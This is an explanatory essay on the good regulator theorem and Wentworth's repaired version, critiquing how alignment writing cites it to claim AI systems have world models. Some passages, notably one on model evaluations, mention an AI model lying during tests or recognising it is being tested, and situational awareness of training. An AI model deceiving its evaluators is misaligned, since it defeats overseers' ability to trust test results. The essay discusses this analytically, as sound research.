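Virgo and colleagues use a different definition of a model to prove a result they describe as "every good regulator has a model". They read Conant and Ashby as concluding that there is no point in designing a regulator without building a model first. They see no reason to give designers that advice, since their own theorem also covers doorstops.

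### Whether the set-up describes regulation

The word "regulator" is open to dispute as well. In the comments under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader asked for a practical example of the system in the theorem and listed reasons for doubting that there is one:

- Low entropy means that the outcomes are narrowly spread, but puts no condition on where they lie. This is why the hunter who misses every bird counts as optimal.
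- There is no time in the set-up, whereas a regulator should keep something nearly constant *over time*.
- The regulator cannot observe the outcome, so it is "working in the dark", and the outcome has no effect on the system.
- Nothing outside the set-up influences the outcome, while in practice something always does.

Harwood replied that old papers on cybernetics use "regulator" loosely, for anything that restricts the range of outcomes. One could also imagine the single round repeating at every time step, in a system with no memory of earlier outcomes. A regulator that minimised entropy in each round would then keep the outcome as constant as possible. It would not need to see the outcome, because it could predict the outcome from the state if it knew how the system worked. The theorem covers only optimal behaviour, not how a regulator might learn how the system works. To account for outside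 influences, Harwood's generalised version allows for randomness that the regulator cannot see.

But Harwood could not think of a practical example that would meet all the objections, and called the set-up a toy model. Harwood is interested in optimisation rather than thermostats, and lower entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, but not sufficient. A thermostat that left a room anywhere between −25°C and 75°C with equal probability would average 25°C, but a better one would keep the room close to 25°C. The commenter answered that a worse thermostat could keep it just as close to 40°C. Harwood conceded that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name, but thought it was too late to change it after 55 years.

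The lack of a target is easy to repair, because the theorem also holds if success means landing in the good set G, but the repaired theorem is no more about models than the original. Repeating the round answers the objection about time only for systems without memory, and most things that people want to regulate have memory. The temperature of a room, for example, depends on what it was a minute ago.

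Feedback is the hardest case to fit into the theorem, because a thermostat responds to the room and not to the weather outside. When Richard Kennaway raised this in the comments under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood suggested drawing the process as a chain of time steps. Another commenter pointed out that this chain would still have no arrow from the weather to the thermostat. At each step the thermostat would respond to the room's previous temperature, so the theorem's central assumption, that the regulator responds to S (here, the weather), would still not hold.

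The set-up does fit machines that never check their results, and one commenter gave dishwashers and washing machines as examples. Another proposed heating a house by measuring only the outdoor temperature and using a good model of how heat passes through the building. Kennaway replied that the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of the adjoining rooms, and the warmth of any people or pets, just to save buying a thermometer. This example is awkward for the paper's title, because the regulator that cannot sense its own results needs a detailed model, while an ordinary thermostat needs only a single measurement.

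## Finding the step the theorem carries in an alignment argument

Texts that cite the good regulator theorem often go in a single sentence from "this system performs well" to "this system contains a model of its world". Some then draw conclusions about what the system knows or wants. There are several intermediate claims, and the theorem supports only one of them.

### The chain from competence to conclusions about AI

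Suppose a grower trains a neural network to run a greenhouse. The network reads the sensors and sets the vents and the heater, and the tomatoes thrive. A visitor cites the 1970 theorem and concludes that the network must understand the greenhouse, and perhaps also that it knows people are training it and has goals of its own. Written out in full, the visitor's argument makes these claims:

| Claim | In the greenhouse | What would support it |
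|---|---|---|
| Competence | The tomatoes thrive | A measure of performance |
| Dependence | The same conditions always get the same settings | The 1970 theorem, if its assumptions hold |
| Information | The settings or the memory carry bits about the conditions | A task in which different conditions call for different settings |
| Sufficient summary | The memory fixes the posterior over the conditions, given all the readings so far | Optimal performance on many possible later tasks, with as little memory as possible |
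| Extractable model | An outsider can work out from the network's choices how opening a vent changes the humidity | Good performance on a wide range of goals that take several steps |
| Internal representation | Part of the network encodes the humidity, and the settings depend on it | Experiments that alter the encoding and record what happens to the settings |
| Use in planning | The network predicts the results of several settings and picks the best | Evidence that it compares predictions before it acts |
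| Further conclusions | The network knows that people are training it, pursues goals, or holds knowledge that the grower could read out | A separate premise for each |

The 1970 theorem establishes the dependence step but none of the steps below it, and it does so only if the network is optimal, sees the full state and never varies its settings needlessly.

A network can satisfy any of these claims and fail the one below it. For example, if the vents are always open, their setting carries no information. The network's memory could hold everything the readings imply about the present humidity but nothing about what opening a vent would do. An outsider might work out the effect of the vents from the network's choices even if the network is a large lookup table. And a network that represents the humidity might open the vents whenever it rises above 80%, without comparing the alternatives.

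The conclusions in the last row matter most to safety researchers and need the most extra support. To know that people are training it, the network would need a model that covers itself and its trainers. But S in the theorem is what the regulator responds to, so even a perfect model of S would cover only the greenhouse.

Planning does not imply lasting goals either. A planner that aims each day for whatever temperature the grower types in has no goal that lasts beyond that day. The network might also spread its estimate of the humidity over thousands of units in a pattern that nobody can decode, so we may be unable to read out what it has learned.

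Some people would add consciousness to the last row. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) allows that an AI network may have a predictive model, but denies that this would make it a candidate for consciousness, because outside agents would still have to build and maintain the model. That reason is open to dispute, but the paper is right that the step from having a model to being conscious needs its own argument.

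A quick way to check whether the theorem supports an argument is to replace "is a model of the system" with what Conant and Ashby proved, "always does the same thing when the system is in the same state". The visitor's argument then becomes "the network always chooses the same settings in the same conditions, so it knows that people are training it", and the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

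An argument that fails this check may still have a true conclusion. Sometimes a counterexample shows that the conclusion is false. In other cases the conclusion is plausible but the cited theorem does not support it, and the remedy is to find better evidence. Deleting the citation and reading what is left helps to tell these cases apart.

### From "be a model" to "contain a model"

Conant and Ashby's title says that a good regulator must *be* a model. Virgo and colleagues distinguish this from *having* a model. In their usage, a regulator is a model if it behaves like a coarse-grained version of the system it regulates, and it has a model if its internal states stand for beliefs about that system. The 1970 theorem is only about being a model, in a very weak sense.

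Later writers often change the theorem's "be" to "contain". One commenter under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives it as "must contain a model of that system" and infers that AI alignment "requires a functional model of intelligence", since an aligned AI would have to regulate outcomes that depend on human thought and changing human values. If we replace that wording with what the theorem proves, the premise is only that the AI always does the same thing when people are in the same state, which would be true even of an AI that refused every request.

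*Business World Model* (2026) goes further. It says the title of the 1970 paper "neatly summarized" the root of the world-model idea, adds a related principle from control theory, and concludes from both that "good control requires an internal predictive model that guides the actions of the agents". The theorem does not establish that the model is internal, that it predicts, or that the agent uses it to choose actions. *Business World Model* does add that a regulator need not hold an exact copy of the system, but this caveat is about the model's accuracy and does not address whether the regulator has a model at all.

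Writing about biology has a similar problem. Virgo and colleagues say the theorem has influenced some work on the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things as acting to keep their sensations predictable. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from living systems, summarizes the theorem "in simple terms" as saying that anything capable of adaptive control over its environment "must have, or embody, a model" of it. The paper then uses "internal model" for anything from a full set of variables for prediction, as in modern AI world models, to something more implicit or "embodied".

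Its example of a simple case is *C. elegans*, a tiny worm whose internal dynamics switch it between movements in a largely preset way. These dynamics describe how the worm moves, but it is not obvious that they model the soil. If "embodying a model" requires no more than this, the claim could be true of almost any AI system and would reveal little about it. The theorem does not support the stronger claim that a system must contain variables that predict the results of its actions, and accepting the weaker claim is not by itself a reason to accept the stronger one.

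### Conclusions that are false as stated

In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), Mick Ashby uses the theorem to help decide which machines, including superintelligent ones, count as ethically adequate. One of his nine requirements for an effective and ethical regulator is predictability, which calls for models "of the system that is being regulated and of the regulator itself" that are accurate enough to rank the possible actions. He calls this "nothing other than the good regulator theorem".

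This version is much stronger than the theorem itself. The 1970 proof covers a single round, so there are no future effects to predict. It does not involve ranking actions or require a regulator to model itself. A system would need a model of itself to know that people were training it, so anyone who accepted this version without checking it would reach one of the most contested conclusions about AI without having to argue for it.

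The requirement is also false as a general claim about effective regulators. Mick Ashby expresses effectiveness as a product of six factors, each between 0 and 1, and one of them is predictability. The floating jetty has no model with which to rank actions, so by this formula its predictability and effectiveness should both be zero, yet it keeps the step to the boat constant. Ashby says that the formula is meant to show how the factors depend on each other and that meaningful numbers are impossible to calculate, but the jetty is a counterexample to that dependence. The requirement is sensible for a self-driving car, because a car in traffic is dangerous if it cannot predict where a cyclist will be in two seconds, but no theorem is needed to show this.

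An earlier abstract with the same title shows how the theorem's conditions get dropped. It says the theorem proved that every *effective* regulator must be a model, and two sentences later it adds that "being effective does not require being optimal". But the 1970 lemma applies only to optimal regulators, so its proof does not cover effective regulators that are not optimal.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a control loop in which a system senses its environment, decides what to do, intervenes and senses again. It attributes to Conant and Ashby the view that the decision-maker "must have a good model" of the environment, and adds that only then can the decision-maker reasonably determine the effects of its interventions. According to the paper, the model may have to include "spatial, temporal, and social structures and dynamics". The argument assumes, without stating it, that the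 decision-maker chooses by predicting effects. A thermostat, the paper's own example of a simple system, does not predict effects, and Conant and Ashby's 1970 set-up does not cover feedback loops like the thermostat's.

Little else in the paper depends on this sentence. The paper's advice to consider later effects when making decisions is reasonable for a company thinking of expanding abroad. Its main claim about AI is that disruption by systems far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and this would hold whether or not those systems had world models.

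People have also applied the theorem to governments because of the word "regulator". Another commenter under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* takes R to be the European Commission and related bodies, S to be AI development, and Z to be its effects on society. The commenter is right that officials lack full knowledge of S, but infers that they "can't minimize entropy in Z" and will probably always fail to be "good" in the 1970 sense. This treats full knowledge of S, which the theorem assumes, as a standard that regulators have to meet. When that assumption fails, the theorem doesn't apply, and the officials may still be doing as well as anyone could. For example, officials who don't know how video models work can still make one outcome more predictable by requiring the same label on every AI-generated video. The commenter called the exercise "a bit hand-wavy" and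 asked for corrections.

*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes the theorem as a means of identifying good regulation. The theorem cannot do this, because bad regulators can also be deterministic functions of the state. The paper also suggests that one-to-one mappings between regulator and system could provide a "reduced representation" that acts as a world model. However, the theorem does not require a one-to-one mapping, and such a mapping is not a reduction because it keeps every state distinct.

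### Plausible conclusions with the wrong support

A reader commenting on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* wrote that Wentworth's results seem to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments", and will do so "for something which resembles expected utility maximization". The reader was impressed that this might be provable, or at least provable under plausible conditions.

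This argument is better than most because it relies on Wentworth's repaired theorem, which does constrain what a regulator remembers. But the theorem assumes the part about expected utility. Wentworth starts with a regulator that makes optimal decisions in the expected-utility sense and works out what it must store. The proof doesn't show that a trained network is such a regulator. The argument also needs the premise that training produces networks that store as little as possible. Training rewards good performance, which may fall well short of the optimum, and a large network may have plenty of memory to spare. Moreover, the information the regulator must store is a posterior over the state of the system, which need not include how the environment changes when the network acts.

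The conclusion may still be true of many networks. The reader asked for pushback, but the replies are about a link in the comment.

*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, a forum post from August 2025, applies the theorem to the people who test AI systems. It says that "the evaluator is in fact a regulator", who tries to produce the outcome "pass" when a system has a desired property and "fail" when it does not. The post argues that as the tasks become more complex, evaluators will need ever more complex models of the tasks, and eventually of the AI systems themselves.

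The set-up does not fit this purpose. Conant and Ashby's regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and an evaluator who passes every model achieves this, because the verdict has zero entropy. If the outcome is instead whether the verdict is correct, the evaluator does have to distinguish good models from bad ones. But a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however complicated the software under test, so the theorem gives no reason to expect growing complexity.

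The post's practical worry does not depend on the theorem. A model that lies during a test may intend to deceive, or it may only have recognised the test and inferred that lying was expected. One respondent did not see what this had to do with the theorem and pointed out that hidden properties are hard to measure in any science. The respondent recommended methods from experimental psychology, such as changing the prompt and the setting to see whether the behaviour persists, checking that the model understands that it is being deceptive, and giving it incentives that would change its behaviour if the deception were intentional.

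Other arguments reach similar conclusions without citing the theorem. *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022) starts from selection pressure, meaning feedback that gradually shapes a system, as training shapes a network. The system starts with no information about what the feedback depends on, so it benefits from learning as much about its surroundings as it can. The post adds that if an action affects the reward only through a long series of intermediate causes, the best action depends on everything else that influences those causes. A system whose actions take a long time to affect the reward therefore gains more from tracking the world.

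This gives a reason to expect information, and perhaps more. But the post first defines world models as "sets of statistical correlations across input-data", which any successful learner has, and later, when discussing planning, treats the world model as a map of causes that the system can run forwards and search. The step to planning also needs an extra premise. The post lists several ways a system could turn its model into actions, including a constant response, a lookup table, a more sophisticated rule and a search for actions that bring about a chosen result. It calls the search "most salient" and derives goals from it, but does not show that training would favour search over the alternatives. A commenter adds that the case for learning everything applies mainly when the system does not know in advance which information it will need.

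Cotra's *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* gives a more direct argument that training pushes models towards awareness of being trained. Developers reward models for understanding what they are and how people interact with them, because this makes them more useful. A deeper understanding of the training process also helps a model predict what it will see next. The 1970 theorem would add nothing to this argument, which already names a mechanism and has premises that researchers can test by measuring whether models gain such knowledge and whether it improves their results.

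A loose citation of the good regulator theorem does no harm when a paper's own theorems don't depend on it, as in two examples. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, quote the 1970 title as "the classical statement" that competent agents must have learned about their environment, but derive their conclusions from their own theorems. They also treat the steps of the argument separately. They prove that a successful agent's memory must distinguish environments that call for different actions, point out that this does not make the environment's full dynamics recoverable from the memory, and add further assumptions before drawing a conclusion about dynamics. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also quotes the title as the classical statement, then turns to a different set-up in which the world and the regulator are two interacting Turing machines (idealised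 computers).

### How the claim spread

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post reported 1,317 citations of the 1970 paper, and Harwood's 2024 count was several hundred higher. These totals include papers that criticise the title's claim, so they don't measure how many authors rely on it. But people kept citing the paper despite the criticism.

The paper's title is a complete sentence that states a striking result, so an author can quote it without reading further. Reading the abstract does little to prevent overstatement, since Conant and Ashby claim there that the theorem holds "under very broad conditions". Restatements of the theorem add to its apparent support. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists both the 1970 paper and a paper by Mick Ashby on the ethical version in its references. A reader might count these as two supports for the claim about models, although the ethical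 version takes that claim from the 1970 paper.

The comments under Harwood's explanation suggest why few people check. One commenter argues that people can accept the good regulator theorem as most accept the Big Bang, because experts agree on it. This works only if the experts have examined the proof, which can't be established from a citation count. Another commenter was surprised that so much work builds on such a limited theorem, and wondered whether people assume that repairs like Wentworth's fix its problems. Those repairs have their own conditions, so an author who relies on them has to cite them and show that the conditions hold.

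For years the main criticisms appeared only on blogs, in posts by Baez (2016) and Wentworth (2021), where someone searching academic journals would probably not have found them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, was a partial exception. It noted that the theorem covers only the simplest *optimal* regulators and that "sufficiently good regulators need not be optimal", but it still described the theorem as relating control to modelling.

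In 2025 several papers on agents and neural networks described the theorem's limits more fully. Richens and colleagues wrote that the theorem shows only that an entropy-minimising agent must have a deterministic policy, under several strong assumptions, and that they do not consider this meaningful evidence of a model. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the 1970 paper had inspired many people, but thought the theorem had little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world. Virgo and colleagues cited both blog posts in a paper for Artificial Life researchers, bringing the criticism into the academic literature.

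The older reading still appears despite the corrections. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) describes the 1970 theorem as asserting that effective controllers "must internally model their environment". It then gives the narrower statement, notes that modern embodied agents violate the theorem's assumptions, and adopts the version by Virgo and colleagues. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, in a version dated July 2026, cites only the 1970 paper for its claim about decision-makers.

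## Using Wentworth's repaired theorem: memory for tasks not yet known

Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* repairs the 1970 theorem in stages. The early repairs drop unrealistic assumptions but still concern only which actions follow which observations. The last repair, which readers have nicknamed the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, concerns what a regulator has to remember.

### Three repairs that constrain only behaviour

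The first repair gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S, and assumes that X determines S, as the date, time and air pressure determine the water level for the motorised jetty. The 1970 proof still works because, for a given action, the outcome depends on X only through S. Averaging the regulator's action probabilities over all the observations that go with one state gives an ordinary policy p(R|S) with the same distribution of outcomes, so the 1970 lemma applies to it. In any one state, an optimal regulator therefore uses only actions that lead to the same outcome, whichever observation it received, and the simplicity condition requires it to use just one of them.

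Most observations leave some uncertainty about the state. Suppose a player looks at the evening sky and then decides whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains the next day. The sky is red, clear, streaky or black, each equally often. Rain follows 20% of red skies, 20% of clear skies, 50% of streaky skies and 80% of black skies.

For cases like this, Wentworth's second repair replaces low entropy with high expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (This also gives the regulator a target, so the hunter who misses every bird no longer counts as optimal.) Expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, and the regulator can maximise each term separately. For an observation x, it maximises

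Σₛ P(s|x) Σᵣ P(r|x) u(r, s),

where u(r, s) is the average utility of taking action r in state s. Apart from the policy itself, the observation enters this expression only through P(s|x), the posterior. A red sky and a clear sky therefore pose exactly the same problem, and whatever is best after one is best after the other.

Two actions can be equally good: if the ticket costs exactly 20p, the player loses nothing by buying after a red sky and refusing after a clear one. Wentworth treats varying the action in this way as needless complexity, in the 1970 paper's sense. The simplest optimal action then depends on X only through the posterior. If X does determine S, the posterior puts all its weight on one state, and the second repair reduces to the first.

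Minimising entropy and maximising utility are closely related. In the comments, Wentworth suggested attaching a string of fair coin tosses to each outcome, with longer strings for worse outcomes, so that a regulator has to avoid bad outcomes to keep the entropy low. Another commenter pointed out that the total entropy is the average length of the string plus the entropy of the outcomes themselves, so a regulator might accept slightly worse outcomes that are more predictable. With finitely many observations, actions and outcomes, lengthening all the strings in proportion fixes this, once their length outweighs any possible difference in the entropy of the outcomes.

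Wentworth was not sure whether the second repair also holds for entropy itself, because the best action after one observation then depends on what the regulator does after the others. Harwood proved in January 2025, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, that it does. Suppose that after some observation the regulator takes action a with probability q and action b otherwise, and hold the rest of its policy fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then

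P(Z) = q Qₐ(Z) + (1 − q) Q_b(Z),

where Qₐ is the overall distribution if the regulator always took action a after that observation, and Q_b is the same for b. Both already include the outcomes that follow every other observation, so the dependence that worried Wentworth is built in. As in the shorter proof of the 1970 theorem, concavity then means that always taking the better of the two actions gives lower entropy than any mixture, unless Qₐ and Q_b are the same distribution. In that case randomising is free, but the simplicity condition rules it out.

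The same argument shows why the action can depend on X only through the posterior. In the canteen, suppose the three deliveries are equally likely and the cook makes soup from both leeks and lentils. Chicken comes in a red van half the time and in a white van the other half. If the cook makes pie when the van is red and curry when it is white, the dishes have the same distribution as if the cook had tossed a coin, and their entropy is 1.25 bits. It would be 0.92 bits if the cook always made pie from chicken. Two observations with the same posterior are equivalent to a single observation, so responding differently to them affects the entropy in the same way as randomising. If the different responses don't raise the entropy, they are again needless complexity.

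All three results concern only the regulator's behaviour, as the 1970 theorem does, because a regulator can act exactly like one that works out the posterior without working it out itself. The ticket player could use a card with four rows ("red: refuse", "clear: refuse" and so on) that contains no probabilities. Harwood adds that "posterior" here means a conditional distribution, so the regulator need not have beliefs or update them. The dishwasher with one cycle satisfies all three results, because a constant action is a function of any posterior.

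### Adding a memory and a later task

In Wentworth's main result, the regulator first observes X and keeps a memory M of it. Later, further information Y arrives and determines which task the regulator faces. The regulator then chooses its action R using only M and Y.

Suppose the ticket player sees the sky in the evening but makes the decision the next morning, in an office with no windows. A colleague offers the ticket at either 35p or 65p, and the player doesn't know in advance which it will be. Buying is worthwhile if the chance of rain is higher than the price, so the best decisions and their average profits are:

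| Evening sky | Chance of rain | Ticket at 35p | Ticket at 65p | Label to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 20% | Refuse (buying loses 15p) | Refuse (buying loses 45p) | A |
| Clear | 20% | Refuse (buying loses 15p) | Refuse (buying loses 45p) | A |
| Streaky | 50% | Buy (gains 15p) | Refuse (buying loses 15p) | B |
| Black | 80% | Buy (gains 45p) | Buy (gains 15p) | C |

The player never needs to tell a red sky from a clear one. But confusing a streaky sky with a black one leads to mistakes at 65p, and confusing a clear sky with a streaky one leads to mistakes at 35p. The smallest memory that permits perfect play therefore has three values, one for each posterior. Label A comes up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, so this memory has an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for remembering the sky.

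If the colleague always asks 35p, the player can just remember "buy" or "refuse". This takes 1 bit but loses the posterior, since "buy" could mean a 50% chance of rain or an 80% chance. Uncertainty about the task forces the player to keep something that resembles knowledge of the weather instead of a ready-made decision.

### Proving both directions

For a given observation x, a *strategy* specifies what the regulator will do in every possible task. The best strategy maximises

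Σ_y P(y) Σₛ P(s|x) Σᵣ P(r|x, y) u(r, s, y).

The utility now depends on the task as well. The proof assumes that the task is independent of the observation and the state, so P(y) is not conditioned on either. In the example, this means that knowing the ticket price doesn't help predict the weather.

*Equal posteriors give equal strategies.* As in the second repair, the observation affects the problem only through P(s|x), so two observations with the same posterior lead to the same problem. If the best strategy is unique, it is the same for both. Wentworth assumes uniqueness to keep the proof short. Without that assumption, a regulator could use different, equally good strategies after a red sky and a clear one, but it would need a different memory value for each. A regulator that stores as little as possible therefore uses the same strategy whenever it can.

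*Different posteriors give different strategies if the set of tasks is rich enough*, meaning that for any two observations with different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one task. The regulator chooses its action from M and Y alone, so two observations that left the same memory would lead to the same action in every task. Observations with different posteriors must therefore leave different memories.

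The first direction shows that M does not need to distinguish observations with the same posterior, so a memory with as little information as possible does not. The second shows that M must distinguish observations with different posteriors. M is therefore the same for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same. Wentworth calls M *isomorphic* to the posterior, and the word is accurate here because each memory value corresponds to exactly one posterior and vice versa. The proof assumes that every variable has finitely many values, though Wentworth expects it to extend to continuous variables by taking limits.

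The theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to store the first part until it decides.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without giving up optimal decisions.
- The later information can select among enough different tasks that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one of them.

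### Removing the conditions one at a time

Minimal storage is the easiest condition to overlook. A player who writes "red", "clear", "streaky" or "black" in a notebook each evening makes perfect decisions but has stored only a recording of X. Anyone who knows how often rain follows each sky can work out the posterior from the notebook, so the notebook is a sufficient summary in the weak sense that it determines the posterior. An unedited film of the sky would be one too, although nobody would call it a model of the weather. Without the minimal storage condition, the theorem proves only that a regulator must keep any information that could change its decisions.

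A limit on hardware may not be enough to satisfy this condition. The three labels have an entropy of 1.5 bits, but two on-off switches have four settings, enough to store either the three labels or all four skies. The limit has to apply to the average information stored. For example, the player could send each label as a string of zeros and ones and be penalized for every digit. The code that is shortest on average uses one digit for A and two each for B and C, which averages exactly 1.5 digits.

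The condition also puts performance strictly ahead of storage. If the regulator can trade one for the other, it may do better to give up the posterior. Here is what the player gains from different memories when the two prices are equally likely:

| What the player remembers | Size of memory | Information about rain | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sky | 2 bits | 0.19 bits | 9.4p |
| Label A, B or C | 1.5 bits | 0.19 bits | 9.4p |
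| Whether the sky was streaky or black | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 7.5p |
| Whether the sky was black | 0.81 bits | 0.14 bits | 7.5p |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3.8p |

If storage costs more than about 2.7p per bit, a player who remembers only whether the sky was black does better than one who remembers the three labels. Wentworth describes storage as costly, but the proof requires a cost that only breaks ties between regulators that perform equally well.

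Wentworth's proof gives no bound for a player whose decisions are good but not perfect. Both of the two-valued memories earn 80% of the maximum, though neither fixes the posterior, and the shortfall can be much smaller than 20%. If the colleague asks 65p on only one morning in a thousand, a player who never distinguishes a streaky sky from a black one loses about 1/4,000 of the possible profit. An optimal player must still remember the difference, because the fourth condition requires only one task in which the best action differs, however rare that task is. Drawing conclusions from good but imperfect performance requires a theorem that accounts for how often each task comes up and how much a mistake reduces the payoff. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves quantitative results of this kind.

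The order in which the information arrives also matters, because the regulator has to keep the posterior only if it loses access to the observation *before* it learns the task. If the colleague names the price while the player is still looking at the sky, the player needs no memory and can use the card of ready-made decisions from the second repair. If the colleague names the price before the player looks, the player can decide on seeing the sky and needs to carry only "buy" or "refuse" to the office.

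Whether a set of tasks is rich enough depends on the posteriors. With yes-or-no bets on a single event, there must be a price between every neighbouring pair of posteriors. Two prices are enough for chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, but a hundred different chances would require 99 prices. Fewer tasks are needed if each is more demanding. If the colleague asks for the exact chance of rain and deducts money in proportion to the square of the error, the best answer is the posterior itself, so this one task is rich enough. But the task is then simply to report the posterior, so it is no surprise that the player has to remember it.

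The posterior has to change the best action; it is not enough for the state to affect how well the regulator does. If the colleague gives the tickets away, rain decides whether the player wins £1 or nothing, but the player should always accept and so has nothing to remember. Wentworth made this point in the comments, when correcting a reader's summary that required every aspect of S to be relevant to the task.

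Another reader suggested that seeking power might give an agent the variety of tasks the theorem requires. The reader took power to be the ability to achieve many different goals, so an agent estimating how much power a plan would give it needs to know how well it could achieve each goal. Wentworth replied that this was exactly the sort of theorem to expect. It is still a conjecture, it covers only agents that seek power, and it would also need the conditions on optimality and storage.

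### What the memory does and does not contain

Wentworth calls M a model and writes that it "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". This requirement gives the theorem a much better claim to be about models than the 1970 result, because the dishwasher now fails. It has no memory and would take the same action whatever the task, but even in the repaired theorem the model's content is narrow.

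First, S is a state of the system, not a law for how that state changes. Label B gives a 50% chance of rain, but it contains nothing about how clouds form or whether the rain will last until Thursday. Part of the player's knowledge of the weather is in the rule that turns skies into labels, and the player's knowledge of the bets is in the rule that turns labels and prices into decisions. The theorem requires these rules to produce optimal decisions but doesn't require either to contain a model.

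S can include an unknown law. If S is whether a coin is fair or biased, and X is a series of tosses, then M has to determine the posterior over the two possibilities, provided that the difference matters for some later task. Anyone who uses the theorem this way has to include the law in S and show that the tasks depend on it, because a theorem about the present state alone doesn't support a conclusion about dynamics.

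Second, the theorem leaves the format of the memory open, as Wentworth acknowledges. The player could remember the words "heron", "teapot" and "anchor" instead of A, B and C, or keep the labels in an encrypted file, so long as the part of the player that makes the decision can decrypt them. With thousands of different posteriors, the code could be so irregular that an outsider would need a complete table to read it. A safety team that wants to find a model inside a system needs a readable encoding, and the proof doesn't guarantee one.

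A commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objected to the phrase "store exactly the posterior" for a related reason. Many different systems have the same optimal M, so one cannot work out the probabilities from M alone. For example, in a town where rain follows red and clear skies 10% of the time, streaky skies 40% of the time and black skies 90% of the time, the player would still group the skies into the same three labels. The commenter suggested that one can recover the posterior from M together with the regulator's best strategies, and so preferred to say that the regulator as a whole encodes it.

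How precisely an outsider can work out the chance behind a label depends on the tasks. With prices of 35p and 65p, players in the two towns make the same decisions in every case, so an outsider who sees both the labels and the decisions can infer only that label B means a chance between 35% and 65%. If the colleague might ask any whole number of pence, the decisions would narrow the chance to within about one percentage point. The fourth condition guarantees that different posteriors get different labels, but recovering the probabilities themselves takes a larger set of tasks.

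The theorem does guarantee that the memory affects behaviour, because any two memory values lead to different actions in at least one task. If someone secretly swaps the player's B for a C, for example, the player will buy at 65p when refusing would be better. Wentworth's conditions therefore guarantee that the memory meets Li and colleagues' test for an internal representation that concerns the effect on behaviour, but not the one that requires a simple mapping.

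### Where the structural conclusion comes from

The repaired theorem supports a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure only because it already makes assumptions about that structure. It assumes that a separate memory holds all the information the regulator keeps from X, and that this memory is as small as possible.

Wentworth acknowledges this in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a later post that lists results about what kinds of agents a selection process tends to produce. One entry considers selection for good outcomes and for memories that hold little information, and concludes that the system's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model". But the same entry says that the agent's parts are *assumed* to follow the layout in the diagram, and that the theorem then justifies calling one of them the model. Even with that assumption, "explicit" is too strong,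 because an encrypted label satisfies the theorem.

To apply the result to a real system, one therefore has to identify the part that serves as M. This is easy for a player with a notebook but harder for a system in which information from X can reach the decision by several routes. If the player remembers one label but also leaves an umbrella by the door after seeing a black sky, the umbrella is part of the memory too, so the label alone need not determine the posterior. A commenter proposed using the theorem to search for M by looking for whatever part of the system's internal state persists between the observation and the decision. That would find candidates, but one would still have to check that no other route carries information and that the memory is minimal. Wentworth told a reader that applying the theorem to a particular neural network would take "some careful setup" of this sort.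 Whether trained networks face the necessary limit on memory is a separate, empirical question.

### The objection that the result is a corollary

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, the post by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, argues that results of this type follow from the minimal map theorem and so add little. *Generalizing Koopman Pitman Darmois*, an essay about summarising data, states that theorem clearly. The posterior over S given X keeps all the information in X that is relevant to S, and we can calculate it from any other summary that does the same.

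Both halves have short proofs. Someone who knows only that the chance of rain is 20% learns nothing more about the rain from hearing that the sky was red rather than clear, so the posterior has lost nothing relevant. Conversely, if a memory has lost nothing relevant, each state has the same probability given the memory as given the full observation. The memory therefore determines the posterior and must contain at least as much information.

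*Minimal Maps Semi Decisions and Neural Representations*, which proves a version of the theorem for yes-or-no questions, says that any other representation is either equivalent to the posterior or loses information. This is true only if we count just the information about the question. The player's notebook is as informative about rain as the three labels, but it also records whether a 20% sky was red or clear, so it loses nothing about rain but isn't equivalent to them. Wentworth's third condition has to remove this extra content.

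The student is right that Wentworth's proof relies heavily on the minimal map theorem, which the post invokes by name. But the minimal map theorem assumes the requirement that the memory lose nothing relevant to S, whereas Wentworth derives it from optimal decisions in a rich enough set of tasks. This derivation takes only a few lines, but it is the step that connects performance to memory, and an argument that starts from an AI system's capabilities needs it.

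The student's second point is that a regulator doesn't need to model the world at all, since modelling the utility of its options is enough. A model of the final state would be enough to choose well, the student argues, but the minimal model covers only the utility of that state. This would explain why model-free reinforcement learning works, in which a system learns how good its actions are without learning to predict what the world will do next. If a system can judge the long-run value of its options, the student writes, the model of the environment "does not seem so important".

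The ticket player shows when this is right. If the ticket always costs 35p, the player can remember the expected profit from buying (−15p, 15p or 45p) and ignore the weather. But remembering which of the three profits applies takes 1.5 bits, while remembering "buy" or "refuse" takes only 1, so a model of utility is sufficient for choosing well but not minimal.

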